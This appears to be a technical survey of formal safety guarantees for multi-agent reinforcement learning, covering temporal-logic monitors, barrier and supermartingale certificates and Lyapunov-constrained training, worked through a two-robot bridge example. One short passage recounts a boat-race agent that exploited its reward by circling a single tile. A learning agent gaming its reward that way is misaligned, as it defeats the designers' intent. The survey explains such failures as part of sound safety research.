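# Lyapunov functions for temporal-logic safety in multi-agent reinforcement learning

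## Learning agents, temporal-logic rules and Lyapunov functions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a number called the reward scores the step. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, such as warehouse robots, drones or cars in a platoon. This training does not guarantee that the agents will avoid any particular behavior. An engineer who needs such a guarantee can write it as a rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and then look for a proof that the agents obey the rule. One way to prove this is with a Lyapunov function, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892 to study the stability of motion. The function assigns a number to every state, and if that number changes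 in a required way at each step, a property of the whole run follows.

Learning, multiple agents, temporal logic and Lyapunov functions come from different fields, and no published method appears to combine all four with a full guarantee. Most work combines two or three.

The example used throughout is two delivery robots that share a one-lane bridge. They must never be on it together, and neither may use it before a signal has flashed.

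### Several agents in one environment

The usual model of multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. All agents act at the same time. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and the joint policy consists of all agents' policies.

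In that definition the agents draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. If the robots are at opposite ends of the bridge and each enters with probability 0.1, both enter with probability 0.01. Each robot looks fairly cautious by itself, but whether "enter" is a safe action for robot 1 depends on robot 2's action.

Learning makes this harder because, as Alechina and Logan point out in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, the agents all update their policies at once, so each faces a problem that keeps changing. The most common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version in which a critic (a learned estimate of future reward) takes the full state and all agents' actions as input during training, while each agent's policy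 takes only that agent's own observation. After training, the agents use their policies without the critic.

A safety function that depends on the whole state can guide training in a simulator that has both robots' positions. On the real bridge, robot 1 cannot evaluate the function unless it can observe robot 2 or receive messages from it.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

Subtracting a penalty from the reward when agents enter forbidden states discourages violations, but training can still favour a policy that occasionally commits them, because it maximises average reward. *FAITH* (2026) writes the penalised reward as r(s, a) − β·max(h(s), 0), where h(s) measures how badly state s breaks a constraint and the designer picks the weight β. Suppose that racing for the bridge earns the team 2 extra units of reward per run but puts both robots on the bridge in one run out of 1,000.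 A penalty of 1,000 each time this happens lowers the racing policy's average reward by only 1 unit per run, so training still favours racing. A penalty of 10,000 would reverse the result, but to choose it the designer must already have a good estimate of how often racing puts both robots on the bridge.

Increasing the penalty weight helps only up to a point. *CSPO* (2026) notes that, for smooth penalties on an average-cost constraint, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. Certain non-smooth penalties match at a finite weight under additional conditions. Large weights also tend to make the training signal noisier and the policy over-cautious. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies a variant of the objective that also rewards randomness in the policy, and obtains approximate rather than exact safety for a large enough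 penalty. These results concern the best policy for the penalised objective, which training a neural network may not find.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between safety and tracking accuracy in two simulated tasks whose target paths deliberately leave the safe region. In one, a simple vehicle should stay in its lane; in the other, a quadrotor should stay below a height ceiling. They trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, with a low and a high penalty for violations, using ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. In the lane task, 1.8% of episodes were free of violations with the low penalty. With the high penalty all of them were, but the sideways tracking error roughly doubled, from 0.53 m to 1.11 m. In the quadrotor task, 47.3% of episodes were free of violations with the low penalty and 99.9%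 with the high one. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because these are baselines in a paper that proposes a competing method, and the tests involved one agent and no temporal logic. The perfect result in the lane task also doesn't establish that violations are impossible. If the 10,000 clean episodes were independent draws from one policy, they would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

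The penalty above also cannot capture rules that depend on the order of events, because it depends only on the present state. Robot 1 being alone on the bridge with the signal dark is allowed if the signal flashed a minute ago, but is a violation if it has not flashed yet. Any function of only the robots' positions and the light has the same value in both cases.

### Writing the bridge rules in temporal logic

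Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions, which are true or false at each step, with temporal operators. Here b1 means that robot 1 is on the bridge, b2 that robot 2 is on it, and g that the signal is flashing. Xφ means that φ holds at the next step, Gφ that it holds from now on, and Fφ that it holds eventually. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ comes true at some step and φ holds at every step before it. The weak version, φ W ψ, also holds if ψ never comes true but φ holds forever.

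The two bridge rules are:

- G ¬(b1 ∧ b2), always not both robots on the bridge (the no-sharing rule);
- (¬b1 ∧ ¬b2) W g, neither robot on the bridge until the signal (the signal rule).

Small formulas of this kind can close loopholes in a reward. Alechina and Logan describe a boat-race game that gives 3 points whenever the boat enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction. The agent learned to move back and forth over one tile instead of sailing the course. Part of their fix is the formula G(up → X(¬up U right)), which means that after the boat reaches the "up" tile, it must not be on that tile again until it has reached the "right" tile.

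A program can check the bridge rules step by step with a monitor, a finite automaton that changes state based on the truth values of the propositions. Three states are enough. The monitor is in "bad" if somebody has broken a rule. Otherwise, it is in "waiting" until the signal flashes and "permitted" afterwards.

| Monitor state | Bridge empty, no signal | One robot on bridge, no signal | Signal, at most one robot on bridge | Both robots on bridge |
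|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | waiting | bad | permitted | bad |
| Permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | bad |
| Bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

The monitor starts in "waiting" and processes the initial state before any robot moves. A robot that enters at the same step as the flash does not break the rule, because "until" constrains only the steps before g.

The last row never leaves "bad" because any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, as *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) states in general form. A bad prefix is a finite initial part of a run that violates the rule however the run continues. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) build monitors with three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. One of their examples is ¬p U init, meaning that p must not happen before initialisation,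 which has nearly the same form as the signal rule. Once init has occurred without an earlier p, that monitor returns "true" and can stop. The bridge monitor never returns "true", because the robots could still meet on the bridge later, so both "waiting" and "permitted" carry the verdict "inconclusive". The software package *LTL3 Tools* produces a monitor from a formula, so such tables need not be drawn by hand.

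The product system pairs each physical state with a monitor state. When robot 1 is at the entrance, robot 2 is far away and the signal is dark, entering breaks the signal rule if the monitor is in "waiting" but is allowed if it is in "permitted". Pairing the states turns a rule about history into a rule about the present: the robots must avoid every pair whose monitor state is "bad". Because the monitor is deterministic, the product is still a Markov game with the same actions and transition probabilities.

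With five positions per robot and a signal that is on or off, the bridge has 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 physical states. The monitor has three states, so the product has 150. With ten robots, and the rules extended to all of them, the monitor still needs three states, but the number of physical states rises to about 19.5 million. Most of the growth therefore comes from the agents. In the construction of Adalat and colleagues, every agent has its own local rule and automaton, so the numbers of automaton states multiply as well.

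### Rules that forbid and rules that demand

Both bridge rules are safety specifications, which means that every violation shows up after finitely many steps, as a bad prefix. Two robots that stay parked forever satisfy both rules. A rule such as "robot 1 eventually crosses" is a liveness property. No finite wait violates it, because the robot might still cross at the next step.

Whether the signal rule uses U or W determines which kind of rule it is. With U, the signal would have to come at some point. The three-state monitor would be the same, but a run that stays in "waiting" forever would now break the rule without ever reaching "bad". *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) shows this with "p until q", where a run can still satisfy or violate the rule after any number of steps with p alone. Some rules can't be confirmed or refuted by any finite observation.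 *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

Adalat and colleagues restrict the grammar so that every formula expresses a safety property. "Not" may apply only to a single proposition, and the only temporal operators are next and weak until. "Always φ" can be written as φ W false. Adding a deadline also turns a requirement into a safety property, because if robot 1 must cross within 60 steps, a failure is visible at step 60.

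Signal temporal logic (STL) can express rules about deadlines and distances. Its propositions are inequalities over real-valued signals, and its operators carry time windows. For example, if d(t) is the distance in metres between the robots, G[0,30](d ≥ 2) requires them to stay at least two metres apart throughout the first 30 seconds. STL also assigns each run a number, called its robustness, that measures how strongly the run satisfies the rule. For "always", robustness is the smallest margin in the window, so a closest approach of 2.4 m gives +0.4 and one of 1.7 m gives −0.3. For "eventually", it is the largest margin. A run satisfies the rule if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Robustness is useful for learning algorithms because it separates a near miss from a comfortable pass, while LTL gives only true or false.

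### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Let x be robot 1's distance in metres from the stop line in front of the bridge, and suppose its policy halves that distance at each step, so the next value is x′ = 0.5x. Let V(x) = x². Then V(x′) = 0.25x², which is smaller than V(x) unless x is zero. From 8 metres, the distances run 8, 4, 2, 1 and the values of V run 64, 16, 4, 1. Because V never rises, a run that starts 8 metres from the line never gets farther away than that. Because V also loses three quarters of its value at each step, the robot converges on the line. The same algebra applies from any starting distance, so neither result requires simulation.

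V is a Lyapunov function for this system. For discrete steps, Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write the condition as V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x − x_d‖), where x_d is the target state and α is a function that grows with the distance from it. If the condition required only that V not rise, the run would stay bounded but might never settle. With x′ = −x, for example, the robot jumps back and forth across zero forever while x² stays constant.

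Convergence to the line does not keep the robot off the bridge. Suppose that it brakes badly and x′ = −0.2x. From 8 metres before the line it lands 1.6 metres past it, on the bridge. V drops from 64 to 2.56, faster than before, and the Lyapunov condition holds without trouble. What the signal rule needs here is a barrier function h, with h ≤ 0 on the safe states and h > 0 on the forbidden ones. Kushwaha and Biron give the discrete condition h(x′) ≤ (1 − η)h(x), for some η between 0 and 1. If h(x) is at most zero, the right-hand side is at most zero as well, so the next state is safe, and so is the one after that. Take h(x) = −x. For the robot that halves its distance, h(x′) = −0.5x, and the condition holds with η = 0.5. For the bad braker, h goes from −8 to +1.6 and the condition fails, as it should. (Many authors flip the sign and call a state safe when h ≥ 0; Yun and colleagues do.)

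The two kinds of function are related, because a Lyapunov function also proves avoidance whenever one of its sublevel sets contains all the starting states and none of the forbidden ones. In the example, V ≤ 64 rules out states more than 8 metres from the line, but this does not help with the bridge.

The same reasoning extends to temporal logic through the product system, where h is a function of both the physical state and the monitor's state, and is positive wherever the monitor is in "bad". With several agents, x′ depends on what all of them do, so the condition constrains the joint policy. If the next state is random, the condition bounds the expected next value of h, which leads to supermartingales.

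Kushwaha and Biron note that the discrete conditions suit reinforcement learning because an algorithm can evaluate them directly on recorded transitions. This test takes little computation, but a proof must show that the conditions hold at every state in the relevant region, including states not visited during training.

### Four strengths of guarantee

"Safe" means different things in different papers. Four meanings are worth keeping apart, from strongest to weakest:

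1. No run violates the rule. Adalat and colleagues define satisfaction this way: every execution that the joint policy can generate must obey the formula.
2. Violation has probability zero.
3. Violation has probability at most p.
4. Average cost stays under a limit. Each violation has a cost, and the expected total, usually discounted, must not exceed a number d.

In a game with finitely many states and actions, a safety specification is violated with probability zero exactly when no possible run violates it. Any violating run has a bad prefix, and this prefix has positive probability because it consists of finitely many steps that each have positive probability. For liveness specifications, the two conditions can differ. A fair coin tossed forever eventually shows heads with probability one, even though a run of only tails is possible. The conditions can also differ when states are continuous,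 because a single exact position may be reachable and still have probability zero.

A bound p on the probability of a violation means little unless its time span is stated. If each step has an independent violation probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps is about 63%. The version that Kushwaha and Biron give covers the whole run and requires the state to be safe at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

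The average-cost limit is the standard form in constrained Markov decision processes, and it permits violations as long as they are rare, low-cost or late. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with constraints that must hold at every time step with probability one, which it calls challenging for learning. Without discounting, a cost of 1 per violation and a limit of d ensure that the probability of any violation is at most d, because the expected number of violations is never smaller than the probability of at least one. This guarantee does not hold with discounting. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so a joint policy that is certain to put both robots on the bridge at step 500, and at no other step, meets a limit of 0.01.

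## Turning a temporal-logic rule into a certificate

Once training ends and every agent's policy is fixed, the current state determines the probabilities of the next one, so the Markov game becomes a Markov chain. The product system is also a Markov chain, because the monitor is deterministic, provided that the policies depend only on the product state. The policies may use the monitor's part of that state, so a robot can act on whether the signal has flashed. Proving that the team obeys a rule therefore means proving a property of one random sequence of product states, s₀, s₁, s₂, ….

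For a function V on product states, PV(s) is the average value of V one step after s. If the next state has V = 3 with probability 0.8 and V = 4 with probability 0.2, then PV(s) = 3.2. A certificate for a random system is a function V that satisfies certain inequalities between PV(s) and V(s) at every relevant state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates the proof rule from the certificate. The proof rule consists of the inequalities and a theorem that any function satisfying them proves that the system meets the specification. This theorem needs to be proved only once for each kind of specification. The hard part in practice is finding a certificate, which has to be done again for each system and each joint policy.

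With the monitor in place, the two bridge rules reduce to the single requirement that the product system never enter a state whose monitor part is "bad". Requirements of this form have the simplest certificate inequalities.

### Barrier conditions on the product system

A barrier certificate for a safety specification is a function B on product states that meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≥ 0 at every state;
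- B(s) ≥ 1 if the monitor is in "bad";
- PB(s) ≤ B(s) at every other state.

If they hold, the probability that the run ever violates the specification is at most B(s₀). *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) states this rule for any region that a system should not leave, and credits it to a 1965 paper by Harold Kushner on the stability of stochastic systems. If the starting state is random, the bound is the average of B over the possible starts.

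The bound can be proved by freezing the run at the first step where the monitor is in "bad". Before that step, the third condition ensures that the expected next value of B is at most its current value, and afterwards B stays constant. The values of B along the frozen run therefore form a supermartingale, so the expected value of B after t steps is at most B(s₀). B is at least 1 on runs that have violated the specification by then and nonnegative on all others, so the probability of a violation within t steps is also at most B(s₀). This bound does not depend on t, so it holds for the whole infinite run.

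If nothing is random, the same conditions give an absolute guarantee. B then never rises before a violation, so a run that starts with B below 1 can never reach a state where B is 1 or more.

For the bridge, suppose that both robots start at their entrances with the signal dark, and that the joint policy sends robot 1 across first. In each step of waiting, the signal flashes with probability 0.2 and robot 1 enters at once, as the rule permits. With probability 0.002, one of the robots mistakes a reflection for the signal and enters too early. While robot 1 is on the bridge, it clears it with probability 0.25 per step, and with probability 0.0001 robot 2 fails to see it and drives on as well. Once robot 1 is across it parks, and robot 2 crosses alone. The following values of B work:

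| Product state | B | Expected next value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, both robots at their entrances | 0.011 | 0.2 × 0.0005 + 0.002 × 1 + 0.798 × 0.011 ≈ 0.01088 |
| Permitted, robot 1 on the bridge | 0.0005 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.0001 × 1 + 0.7499 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00047 |
| Permitted, robot 1 across | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 1 | no condition |

In each of the first three rows, the expected next value of B is no larger than its current value, so the robots break one of the two bridge rules with probability at most 1.1%.

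Solving this small system's equations exactly shows that the violation probability is 1.03%, so the certificate slightly overestimates the risk. Another certificate could match the exact value. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) include the standard converse result, which holds for both discrete and continuous states: if the true probability of a violation is at most q, some function satisfies the three conditions with a starting value of at most q. One such function gives the violation probability from each starting state. From any safe state, the chance of ever violating the specification equals the average of that chance over the next states, so the third condition holds with equality. This function is also the expected undiscounted cost if the first violation costs 1 and nothing else costs anything. Reinforcement learning routinely estimates such functions, although an estimate from data may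 not satisfy the inequalities.

### Risk that never stops

Suppose instead that the robots shuttle back and forth all day, and that after the flash they end up on the bridge together with probability 0.0001 at each step. Given enough time, they will almost certainly collide. Any function that meets the barrier conditions must have B(s₀) ≥ 1, so the bound is useless.

The third condition can be weakened to PB(s) ≤ B(s) + c, which lets B rise on average by up to a small constant c, called the drift, at each step. The probability of a violation within T steps is then at most B(s₀) + cT. The proof applies the earlier argument to B(s_t) + c(T − t). The second term falls by c at each step, which cancels the permitted rise in B, so the sum is a supermartingale until the first violation. The sum starts at B(s₀) + cT, is non-negative up to step T, and is at least 1 at a violation.

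For the shuttling robots, we can set B to 0.01 in "waiting", 0 in "permitted" and 1 in "bad", with c = 0.0001. From "waiting", the expected next value is 0.002 + 0.798 × 0.01 = 0.00998, and from "permitted" it is 0.0001. Over T = 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.01 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.11, which is close to the true probability of about 0.104.

The bound reaches 1 after 9,900 steps, which is under three hours if a step lasts a second. Keeping the bound at 0.11 for an eight-hour day of 28,800 steps would require a drift of about 0.0000035. A certificate with drift therefore gives a weak bound unless the drift is small compared with one divided by the number of steps.

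### Rules that need something to happen once

Two parked robots satisfy both bridge rules, so the rules don't guarantee that robot 1 gets across. To prove that it does, one needs a function that decreases on average until the robot has crossed. A ranking supermartingale for a set of target states is a non-negative function V with PV(s) ≤ V(s) − ε at every state outside the target, where ε is a positive constant. If such a function exists, the run reaches the target with probability one, and takes at most V(s₀)/ε steps on average, because each step outside the target lowers V by at least ε on average and V cannot go below zero.

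In the single-crossing example, V can be 9 in the waiting state, 4 while robot 1 is on the bridge, and 0 once it is across or the monitor is in "bad". The expected next values are 7.98 from the waiting state and 3.00 from the bridge, so V falls by at least 1 per step on average, and the expected episode length is at most 9 steps. The episode can end in a crossing or a violation. The barrier certificate shows that the probability of a violation is at most 0.011, so the probability that robot 1 gets across with neither rule broken is at least 0.989. Crossing without a violation is a reach-avoid specification, in which the system must reach a target and avoid forbidden states on the way.

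A single function, called a reach-avoid supermartingale, can also bound both the probability of a clean crossing and the average time. It is non-negative, is at least 1 on forbidden states, and falls by at least ε on average at every state outside the target where its value is below 1. The values of B in the table meet these conditions with ε = 0.00002. They again give a probability of at least 0.989 for a clean crossing, but the bound on the average time is now 0.011/0.00002 = 550 steps, while the true average is about 9. Using two functions takes more work but gives a much tighter bound on the time.

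Some systems have some chance of never reaching the target. Abate and colleagues consider a random walk on the whole numbers that starts at 10 and moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. It hits 0 with probability (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.67, so no ranking supermartingale for "hits 0" can exist on all the numbers, because it would prove that the probability is one. They therefore restrict the walk to levels x below a cap y. The function y − x then falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the walk eventually reaches 0 or y with probability one. A barrier function gives an upper bound on the probability that it reaches y first, and subtracting this from one gives a lower bound on the probability of hitting 0. The lower bound is 0.62 with the cap at 50, 0.66 at 100 and 0.6702 at 200, against a true value of 0.6703.

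### Rules about what happens again and again

Robots that make deliveries all day may need a rule such as "if robot 1 keeps coming back to the entrance, it keeps getting onto the bridge". A Streett condition can express this. It consists of pairs (R, S) of sets of states, and a run satisfies it if, for every pair, the run visits R only finitely often or visits S infinitely often. In the example, R contains the states in which robot 1 waits at the entrance, and S contains those in which it is on the bridge.

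Deterministic automata with Streett conditions can express every LTL formula. They can also express every omega-regular specification, a somewhat larger class that contains all the rules a finite automaton can recognise on infinite runs. A safety specification is the special case in which R is the "bad" state and S is empty. The monitor never leaves "bad", so visiting it finitely often means never visiting it. Büchi automata, which only require infinitely many visits to one set, are simpler, but some formulas need a Büchi automaton that can choose between several next states, and the product would then no longer be a Markov chain.

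Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first supermartingale certificate for this whole class. For each pair it requires a non-negative function V, called a Streett supermartingale, and positive constants ε and M such that:

- PV(s) ≤ V(s) − ε if s is in R but not in S;
- PV(s) ≤ V(s) + M if s is in S;
- PV(s) ≤ V(s) at all other states.

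Each visit to R outside S therefore lowers V by at least ε on average, and V can rise on average only when the run visits S. Since V is non-negative, it cannot keep falling forever, which suggests that a run cannot visit R infinitely often and S only finitely often. A theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund makes this argument rigorous. Let V_t, U_t and W_t be non-negative random quantities such that, given the run so far, the expected value of V_{t+1} is at most V_t − U_t + W_t. Then, with probability one, either the sum of all the U_t is finite or the sum of all the W_t is infinite. Here U_t is ε when the run is in R outside S, W_t is M when it is in S, and each is 0 otherwise. If the run visits S only finitely often, the sum of the W_t is finite, so with probability one the sum of the U_t is finite too. Each visit to R outside S adds ε to that sum, so there can be only finitely many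 such visits, and the pair holds.

Suppose that robot 1 gets onto the bridge with probability at least 0.25 in each step at the entrance. Let V be 0 when it is on the bridge and 4 everywhere else. At the entrance the expected next value is at most 3, so the first inequality holds with ε = 1. On the bridge V can rise from 0 to 4, which M = 4 allows. Elsewhere V is already 4 and cannot rise. Therefore, with probability 1, robot 1 never waits forever. This example ignores collisions, which would end the service for good.

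Earlier certificates could show that a system visits a set infinitely often, or that it eventually stays in a set forever, but only if one of the two held with probability one. The 2024 paper gives an example in which neither does. A process on the integers starts at 0 and then runs, with equal probability, through either the positive numbers or the negative odd numbers. With probability one, it visits even numbers infinitely often or eventually stays negative, but each alternative has probability one half. The Streett pair is R = {x ≥ 0} and S = {even numbers}, and the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers is a Streett supermartingale for it.

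Most certificates also need a supporting invariant, which is a set that contains the starting state and that the process cannot leave. The inequalities then have to hold only inside this set. Abate and colleagues show why in a case much like a robot approaching a stop line. A position x starts at 100 and follows x′ = 0.5x + w, with w uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1. It must settle between −1 and 1 without first going below −1. The automaton for this rule has a state "outside" for x still above the band, a state "settled", and a state "failed" that it never leaves. The function V is x + 1 in "outside" and 0 in the other two. From any x ≥ 1, the expected next value of V is at most 0.5x + 1, which is at least 0.5 below its current value, so the process spends only finitely many steps outside the band. In "failed", however, V would have to fall by ε forever, which no non-negative function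 can do, so the invariant must exclude that state. Requiring x ≥ −0.2 is enough, because 0.5x + w is then at least −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, so x never gets as low as −1.

(In this construction the automaton reads the state that the system is leaving, so it reacts one step later than the bridge monitor. For infinite runs this makes no difference, but a bound over T steps would have to allow for the extra step.)

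The same paper includes a program that searches for the function, the invariant and the controller's parameters together, using templates that are linear in the state. It took between 0.09 and 29 seconds on each of eleven test problems. In one problem, a heating controller had to keep a room below 310 kelvin and also ensure that, if the room is cold infinitely often, it is hot infinitely often. Finding the function, invariant and parameters took 28.6 seconds. A similar problem took 4.6 seconds when the controller had a built-in rule to cool the room above 305 kelvin and the invariant was supplied in advance. This suggests that finding the invariant takes much of the time, though the two controllers were not identical. Every test specification concerns a single number, such as a temperature or the position of a random walk.

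### Probabilities below one

A Streett supermartingale shows that a rule holds with probability one, but robots that occasionally misread the signal can't be expected to meet that standard. Abate and colleagues (2025) extend the method to probabilities below one. They look for a region I that the system has only a small probability of leaving. A barrier function V₀ shows that the run stays in I forever with probability at least 1 − V₀(s₀). Streett supermartingales, one for each pair, show that a run that stays in I satisfies the Streett condition with probability one. The rule therefore holds with probability at least 1 − V₀(s₀). In the delivery example, the region I would contain all the states in which no robot has yet broken a bridge rule.

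Applying the method to the negated formula gives an upper bound on the probability that the original formula holds. In one example, the upward-drifting walk now starts at 50 and must stay at 10 or more until it remains at 100 or more forever. The two bounds place the probability between 0.80 and 0.81.

The argument depends on shift-invariance: adding or removing a finite beginning does not change whether a run satisfies the condition. "Reach 0 at some point" is not shift-invariant, because deleting the step at which the run hits 0 can change whether the run satisfies it. The automaton converts such conditions into the form "visit R finitely often or S infinitely often", which is shift-invariant. For shift-invariant conditions, the paper proves that a suitable region always exists. The region can give the exact probability when there are finitely many states, and can come arbitrarily close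 to it on general state spaces.

The tightness of the computed bounds depends on the type of function the program searches over. For the walk that starts at 10 and should keep returning to 0 (where it stays once it arrives), the true probability is again 0.6703. Polynomials of degree 2 gave a lower bound of 0.380 in under 9 seconds, and polynomials of degree 5 gave 0.621 in 88 seconds. For the upper bound, the program used an exponential template and obtained 0.671. The true probability decays exponentially with the starting level, so polynomials can only approximate a curve that the exponential template matches exactly. In a second test, the walk starts at 50 and must reach 100 before it falls below 10. The interval shrank from [0.610, 1.000] at degree 2 to [0.807, 0.880] at degree 5, and the classical formula for such walks gives 0.828.

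*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) obtains an exponential bound from simpler functions, under stronger assumptions. The safety function must be at most some negative number η at the start and at least 0 at the automaton's rejecting states. While the function is at most zero, it must fall by at least ε per step on average, and each one-step change must lie in an interval of fixed length M. The probability that it ever reaches zero is then at most exp(8ηε/M²). For example, this can bound the probability that a random walk ever climbs 100 levels above its start, if each step moves up one level with probability 0.49 and down one level with probability 0.51. The function is the height above the start minus 100, so η = −100, ε = 0.02 and M = 2. The bound is exp(−4), or 0.0183, which agrees with the exact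 probability to three significant digits. A barrier function as defined earlier would need an exponential shape to give an equally tight bound.

However, the limit on one-step changes excludes some common models. If the random disturbance is Gaussian, a function that is linear in the position cannot satisfy the limit, because arbitrarily large jumps are possible. The method of Henzinger and colleagues also uses a different automaton, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may make choices early in a run but is deterministic later. The certificate therefore includes a second function for the visits to accepting states. Both functions must satisfy their inequalities under the same choice at each step, because otherwise no single controller would satisfy both.

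### When a certificate must exist

In the 2024 and 2025 results, finding a certificate proves that the rule holds, but failing to find one does not prove that the rule is false. The functions tried may be too simple, or the proof rule may have no solution for this system. The 2025 paper by Abate and colleagues shows that its choice of region loses nothing, or arbitrarily little, but its method is complete only if the probability-one part is also complete. The 2024 paper had left open whether that part is complete for Streett supermartingales.

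A casino example from Abate and Ichtchenko shows that a rule can hold even when no Streett supermartingale exists to certify it. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. Once in debt, the gambler can keep betting on credit, but the coin then favours the casino. With probability one the gambler ends up in debt forever, so the rule "solvent only finitely often" holds. A Streett supermartingale for this rule would have to fall by ε on average at every solvent state and never rise on average elsewhere, which would cap the expected number of solvent steps at V(s₀)/ε. But that number is infinite, because a fair random walk takes infinitely long on average to get from one dollar into debt.

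Their remedy breaks a Streett condition into simpler parts. For each pair (R, S), they add a set J of states outside R from which the chance of ever returning to R stays below some fixed number less than one. Inside the region I, the run must then be certain to reach S, reach J or leave I. Each visit to J gives the run at least a fixed positive chance of never returning to R, so the probability of visiting both J and R infinitely often is zero. In the casino, J is the set of debt states. The proof that the gambler reaches debt uses a function that may stay level on average but must not rise. From any given value, the function must also have some minimum chance of dropping by some minimum amount. The gambler's wealth plus one is enough, since it drops by 1 with probability one half.

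This decomposition exists for every Markov chain that satisfies the Streett condition with positive probability, on any state space. The full set of certificates is complete under the narrower assumption that the states are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Then every omega-regular rule that holds with probability one has a certificate, and rules that hold with a smaller probability have certificates whose bounds are arbitrarily close to the true probability. The restriction comes from the proof rules for arrival with probability one, which are known to be complete only on countable state spaces. The bridge model, with 150 product states, satisfies the assumption, but models of robots with real-valued positions and speeds do not. The restriction does not affect pure safety specifications, because the converse result for barrier functions holds on any state space.

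Completeness requires more functions. For k pairs, the 2025 method needs k + 1, while one of the two rules of Abate and Ichtchenko needs 3k + 1, along with the sets J. Completeness also guarantees only that a function exists, not that a polynomial of moderate degree or a neural network of practical size can represent it, or that a search will find it.

### A team as one large system

All of these results combine certificates with temporal logic for a single stochastic process, and several also search for a controller. None covers multiple agents or uses reinforcement learning to train a policy. The results apply to a team only when it is modeled as one large system, whose state contains every agent's state and whose transition probabilities already include the joint policy. The theorems still hold for that system, but finding and checking a certificate takes more work with each added agent.

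A finite product system has one inequality for each safe product state. Two robots on the bridge have at most 150 product states, while ten robots have up to 58.6 million. Each inequality also averages over the joint outcomes of a step. If each robot either moves or fails to move, ten robots have 1,024 joint outcomes per step.

With continuous states, polynomial templates grow quickly too. The largest that Abate and colleagues used in their 2025 experiments was a general polynomial of degree 5 in one variable, which has 6 coefficients for each automaton state. Their two runs that bounded a probability with such polynomials took 59 and 88 seconds. A robot that moves in a plane has two position and two velocity coordinates, so a polynomial of the same degree has 126 coefficients per automaton state for one robot, 1,287 for two, and about 1.2 million for ten. A neural network would not need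 a coefficient for every term, but it would still take the states of all ten robots as input, and a proof would have to cover every combination of those states.

The certificate is also specific to one joint policy, and training changes that policy with every update. If robot 2 learns to drive faster, PB changes at every state where robot 2's action matters, even where robot 1 behaves exactly as before, and the inequalities at all those states need checking again.

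## Lyapunov constraints during the training of one agent

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) avoid the need for a new proof after every training update. They compute a Lyapunov function for the current policy, leave some slack in it, and allow only updates for which the same function still works. Earlier uses of Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, which go back to a 2002 paper by Perkins and Barto, relied on hand-designed functions, whereas the 2018 method computes the function from the safety limit itself. The method has only one agent and no temporal logic, but a monitor can supply the temporal-logic rule.

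### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one agent. The agent starts in state s₀ and tries to minimise a cost c(s, a), which is a reward with the sign flipped. A constrained Markov decision process adds a constraint cost d(s) ≥ 0 and a limit d₀ on its expected total. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within some maximum number of steps, so they can add up costs without discounting. For a policy π, let C_π(s) and D_π(s) be the expected totals of c and d from state s to the end of the run. The problem is to minimise C_π(s₀) subject to D_π(s₀) ≤ d₀.

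If any policy meets the limit, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose its actions at random. Linear programming finds one when the model is known and finite. Learning is harder because the limit applies to the whole run. Whether a riskier action in one state keeps the agent within the limit depends on how often the agent visits that state and on the risks it takes everywhere else.

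The classic approach, the Lagrangian method, adds λ·d(s) to the ordinary cost and adjusts the weight λ until the limit holds. Chow and colleagues point out that only the final policy is sure to respect the limit. This is a drawback for a robot that learns on a real bridge, because it also has to execute the earlier policies, which may exceed the limit.

### One inequality per state

The method starts from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. A Lyapunov function L for this baseline is non-negative, is zero once the run has ended, has L(s₀) ≤ d₀, and satisfies

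d(s) + PL(s) ≤ L(s)

at every other state, where PL(s) is the average value of L one step later under the baseline. L(s) works like a budget for the rest of the run. The cost at this step plus the average budget at the next must fit into the budget at s.

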